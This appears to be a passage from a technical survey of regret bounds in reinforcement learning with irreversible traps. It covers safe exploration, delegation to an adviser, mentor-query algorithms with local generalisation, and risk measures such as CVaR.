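The diameter can also be infinite because the learner cannot reach some states. Sublinear regret is still possible in that case, unlike when there are states the learner cannot leave. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another gives nothing but leads with probability ε to a state where the learner can earn 1 per step. If ε is zero, the learner cannot reach that state and the diameter is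 infinite. The learner can never be sure that ε is zero, so it has to keep testing the second action, which makes logarithmic regret impossible. But each test loses only 0.5, and the algorithm TUCRL keeps regret at order √T.

### Judging the learner only on the states it reaches

One way to get a low regret without excluding traps is to change the comparison. Instead of giving the benchmark its own run, this definition asks at each step what the benchmark would have done in the learner's current state:

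Σₜ ( r(sₜ, π⋆(sₜ)) − r(sₜ, aₜ) ),

where sₜ and aₜ are the learner's state and action. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner in Hell then counts as successful. All actions there are equally good, so it has no regret from the second step on.

In the earlier example without resets, a learner that grabs instead of waiting earns 0.5 more than the benchmark at the first step and 0.8 less at every later step, so it falls 7,998.7 short over 10,000 steps. If regret is measured on the states the learner actually visits, it is −0.5, because the learner has no choice after the first step and so adds no further regret.

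A more careful definition compares long-term values instead of immediate rewards. It counts the fatal step, but only once. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering Hell adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to the regret, and later steps add nothing. The total is still 100 after a million steps, so it looks sublinear. Jaksch and colleagues object that such a sum gives every step the same weight, which is contrary to the idea of discounting.

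Kosoy (2019) proves in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that the value lost at each step t, weighted by γᵗ and summed along the learner's own path, equals the learner's true discounted regret. Comparing values on the learner's own states is therefore sound. The total looks harmless only because the discount factor stays fixed while the number of steps grows.

Another version of regret applies to learners that divide one long run into artificial episodes. In each episode, it compares the learner with a policy that behaved identically until that episode and acts optimally from then on. Kosoy notes that this comparison takes any earlier entry into a trap as given, and that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter because they explore at random.

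Leike gives a condition under which good behaviour from now on does imply low regret. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the expected gap between its future value and the best possible future value, given its history so far, goes to zero. Thompson sampling has this property even in environments with traps. To get sublinear regret, Leike adds a *recoverability* assumption, which requires that the difference between the best future values expected at step t after always acting optimally and after following the worst possible policy goes to zero as t grows.

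This assumption is very demanding under ordinary discounting, because the learner looks only a fixed distance ahead and recovery must become ever faster. It is easier to satisfy if the learner gradually looks further ahead. It fails in Heaven or Hell under any discounting, because the difference is always 1.

Judging the learner on its own states makes sense when its actions don't affect which states come next, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients. If actions do affect later states, low regret in the ordinary sense requires some protection against traps. This protection can come from prior knowledge, such as the known safe policies used in CMDPs, or from outside help.

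### Exploring only where return is likely

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) lets the learner explore only if it can probably get back. The learner starts at a home state with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible MDPs. An exploration policy is safe at level q if there is a return policy that brings the learner home with probability at least q after it is recalled at a random time. A novice flying a model helicopter explores this way by staying low enough to land at any moment.

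Moldovan and Abbeel show why three simpler definitions fail:

- Safety is not a property of single states or actions. An action with a 10% chance of a crash may be acceptable once, but ten uses in a row leave only a 35% chance of survival.
- It isn't enough that a way back certainly exists. If it is equally likely to be on the left or on the right, and the wrong turn is fatal, the learner returns only half the time.
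- The average of the possible MDPs can be misleading. Suppose a door is either always open or permanently locked, with equal probability. On average it opens on half of all attempts, so a planner that uses averages expects to get through eventually. The true chance is 50%, however often the learner tries.

Deciding whether any safe exploration policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They plan with average transition probabilities but subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the chance of return. They then solve an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy and a constrained MDP to find the best exploration policy that keeps this lower bound at q or above.

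In the grid-world tests, each square had a height that the learner could discover from nearby. A standard exploration method got stuck in places it couldn't climb out of, while the safe method mapped the whole area. In another test, moving east was safe with probability 0.8. The safe method made this move only when the required safety level was 0.6 or below, because its lower bound on safety counted the 20% risk of failure as 40%.

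The approach has no regret bound, and the return condition alone can make regret linear. Suppose home gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a one-way door leads to a state that gives 1. At safety level 1 the learner is not allowed through the door, even if it knows what is on the other side, so its regret grows by 0.5 at every step. In Heaven or Hell, neither action allows a return, so the condition does not favor Heaven. The guarantee also depends on the initial belief, because if the learner wrongly rules out a danger, the calculated chance of return is wrong.

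### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy lets the learner hand over single decisions. At each step it either acts itself or delegates, in which case an adviser acts and the learner sees both the adviser's action and the next state. The adviser must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still achievable.
- It takes an optimal action with probability greater than some p > 0.

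The second condition is weak. A bandit has no traps, so an adviser who picks one of A arms at random qualifies for any p below 1/A. A learner that always delegated to this adviser would have linear regret, so it has to learn to do better than the adviser.

The learner knows the reward of every state and has N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities and how the adviser behaves. Rewards are discounted by γ, and T = 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the length of the run. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check:

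1. At the start of every interval of about T^(1/4) steps, draw a hypothesis according to the current beliefs and adopt an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, go through all remaining hypotheses. If the adviser might take this action under every one of them, take it. Otherwise delegate.
3. Update the beliefs after every step.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below about T^(−1/4).

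Because the adviser never enters a trap, step 2 can treat any action the adviser might take as safe. In Heaven or Hell, the adviser takes action 1 under one hypothesis and action 2 under the other. Neither action passes the check, so the learner delegates once and reaches Heaven.

The number of delegations is small because each one provides information. Suppose the learner wants to take an action that fails the check. The adviser takes this action with probability greater than p under the hypothesis the learner has drawn, but never takes it under some other remaining hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least c, where c is the cut-off in step 4, so the adviser's choice provides information of order cp on average. The learner's initial uncertainty is log N, so it can delegate at most about log N/(cp) times, which is of order T^(1/4).

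The average regret per step has four sources, each of order T^(−1/4) for fixed N and p:

- The learner may discard the true hypothesis, which has a probability of at most about cN.
- It may end an interval in a worse state than the optimal policy would have reached, although not in a trap.
- It loses reward while it finds out which hypothesis is true.
- It loses reward in intervals in which it delegates.

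Total regret is therefore of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, T = 10⁸ gives about 100 delegations and an average regret of 0.01 per step. Including the constants makes the bound much weaker. If the theorem's unspecified constant is taken to be 1, then with ten hypotheses, four actions, p = 0.1 and moderate losses from ordinary mistakes, the bound falls below 1 per step, and so becomes informative, only once T exceeds about 350 million.

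Kosoy's result covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. The adviser has to recognise every trap in every state, including states it would never have reached alone. The learner can still enter a trap if it discards the true hypothesis. A larger T makes this less likely because it lowers the cut-off for discarding a hypothesis.

### Why slowly growing regret is not enough

Logarithmic regret is the best a reliable learner can achieve in a bandit, but it would be useless as a bound on disasters. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) expresses the chance of surviving T steps without a reset as the product of (1 − εₜ), where εₜ is the chance of entering a trap at step t. The table gives this product for four kinds of risk.

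| Risk at step t | Sum of the risks over T steps | Survival, T = 10,000 | Survival, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 · T | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | about log T | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | at most 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T^(−5/4) | T^(−1/4) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the second row, the average risk per step goes to zero and the sum of the risks grows only logarithmically, yet the learner almost certainly ends up in the trap. *REVERSAL-BENCH* concludes that every learner that can't avoid irreversible hazards completely will end up there. The third row is a counterexample, because the risk falls fast enough to leave a chance that the learner never enters the trap. For that chance to approach 1 as runs get longer, the sum of the risks has to shrink as T grows, as in the last row.

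Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, seek "subconstant" regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. The learner's regret is the difference between a mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own.

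A sum of risks can shrink as the run gets longer because the learner knows T in advance and is more careful from the first step when T is large. Without knowing T, the learner would follow the same rules for every length of run, and its chance of having entered a trap could never fall over time. If that chance is ever above zero, regret against a benchmark that avoids the trap grows linearly with T.

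Plaut and colleagues (2025) write that the usual "doubling trick" removes the need to know T. It restarts the algorithm with twice the planned length each time the current plan runs out. This works when early mistakes have no lasting effect, but it can't preserve subconstant regret, because a restart doesn't free a learner already in a trap.

### Asking a mentor and generalising

Kosoy's learner could go through a short list of hypotheses. The learner in the 2025 work has infinitely many possible states, each described by n numbers, because a robot or a doctor may never meet exactly the same state twice. At any step, the learner can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state. Regret is the expected reward of the mentor's own run minus that of the learner's run, with both starting from the same state.

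The learner has to transfer what it learns to similar states, which requires an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*. Under this assumption, if the learner in state s copies the action that the mentor took in another state s′, the probabilities of the next state differ from those under the mentor's action in s by at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′. For example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as a 3 mm spot.

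This assumption isn't enough by itself. The 2024 work proves that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, a learner that asks only a sublinear number of times is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The learner must therefore know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One suitable measure is the Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of prediction mistakes that the worst sequence of states can force on the best deterministic learner. The VC dimension also works if the next state is random enough.

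Plaut and colleagues build their algorithm in three steps, which they call reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one.

The first step starts with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action, receives the correct answer every time, and makes only about d log T mistakes in total. The learner instead queries the mentor only k times, at random moments, and updates the algorithm only then. This raises the expected number of mistakes to about (T/k) · d log k.

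The second step limits the harm from each of these mistakes. The learner follows the predicted action only if the mentor has taken the same action in a state within distance ε of the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor. By local generalisation, each remaining mistake changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most Lε, so the total risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. The learner must ask more questions, on the order of 1/εⁿ, because it needs examples near every state it may visit.

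The right choice of ε and k makes the risk shrink while the share of steps with a question also goes to zero:

- ε = T^(−1/(n+1)),
- k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

With n = 1 and T = 10⁸, for example, ε is 0.0001 and k is one million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so together they add at most about 0.01.

The third step turns low risk into high reward without changing the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts:

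- **State-based regret** is what the mentor's actions earn on the mentor's states, minus what they would earn on the learner's states.
- **Action-based regret** is what the mentor's actions would earn on the learner's states, minus what the learner's own actions earn there.

When the learner is in Hell and the mentor is in Heaven, all the regret after the first step is state-based. If the learner grabs and the mentor waits, the state-based regret over 10,000 steps is 7,999.2 and the action-based regret is −0.5. Regret measured on the learner's own states includes only the action-based part, which is why it did not reflect the trap.

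To bound the state-based part, Plaut and colleagues count any difference between the learner's next state and the mentor's as a "catastrophe". The total risk from the second step then limits how far the distributions of their states can differ at any time. A difference can last for the rest of the run and add up to 1 to the regret at each step, so the state-based regret is at most T times the total risk. Because that risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), the regret grows only as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithms, rather than linearly. The number of questions grows at the same rate.

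Both are sublinear, but only barely when n is large:

| Numbers describing a state, n | Growth of regret and questions | Increase in T needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.75 | 16 times |
| 2 | T^0.83 | 64 times |
| 5 | T^0.92 | 4,096 times |
| 10 | T^0.95 | 4.2 million times |
| 100 | T^0.995 | about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

The exponential dependence on n comes from having to cover an n-dimensional space with examples, not from traps. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for MDPs with infinitely many states in which the learner can recover from every error.

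Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, needs an exact measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and assumes the learner can fully observe the state. The learner learns only from the mentor's answers, so it learns nothing from a near miss. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

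Plaut and colleagues use a weaker benchmark than Kosoy. They compare the learner with the mentor, who may be far from optimal, whereas Kosoy compares it with the best possible policy, even if the adviser is mediocre. Under the weaker benchmark, a learner that follows its mentor into Hell has no regret.

### When the score is not the mean

All of these regret bounds concern expected or average reward, but the result with a mentor extends to CVaR. If the mentor and the learner start together, each mistake the learner makes while they are in the same state separates their paths with probability at most Lε. The chance that they ever separate is therefore at most Lε times the expected number of mistakes, which is the same shrinking risk as before. If they never separate, their returns differ by at most the number of mistakes. The expected difference between the two returns is thus sublinear. The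 CVaR of a return can change by at most 1/τ times that difference, so regret against the mentor's CVaR over the whole run is also sublinear, with an extra factor of 1/τ.

That factor can be large. Suppose T = 10⁸ and the learner has a 1% chance of separating from a mentor in Heaven and spending the whole run in Hell. Its mean return is 99% of the mentor's, but its CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 80% of the mentor's. A mentor who aims for the best CVaR may also need to consider the reward collected so far. The learner would then have to observe this total as part of the state, which raises n by one.

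The same extension fails for entropic risk with a fixed λ. At λ = −1, the mentor's return of 100 million scores 100 million. With a 1% chance of Hell, the learner scores −log 0.01, or about 4.6. Reducing that chance to one in a million raises the score only to 13.8. To keep this regret sublinear, the chance of Hell would have to shrink roughly like exp(−|λ|T), but the mentor result gives only a small power of 1/T.

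In Kosoy's setting, whether an action is a trap depends on expected long-run reward. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 0.5 forever, and another leads to Heaven with probability 0.99 and to Hell otherwise. The second has the higher expected long-run reward, so the first counts as a trap, and a suitable adviser must never take it. CVaR at τ = 0.01 is the mean reward over the worst 1% of cases, which is 0.5 per step for the first action and 0 for the second. An adviser who maximizes CVaR would therefore take the first action, violating a condition that the regret bound requires.
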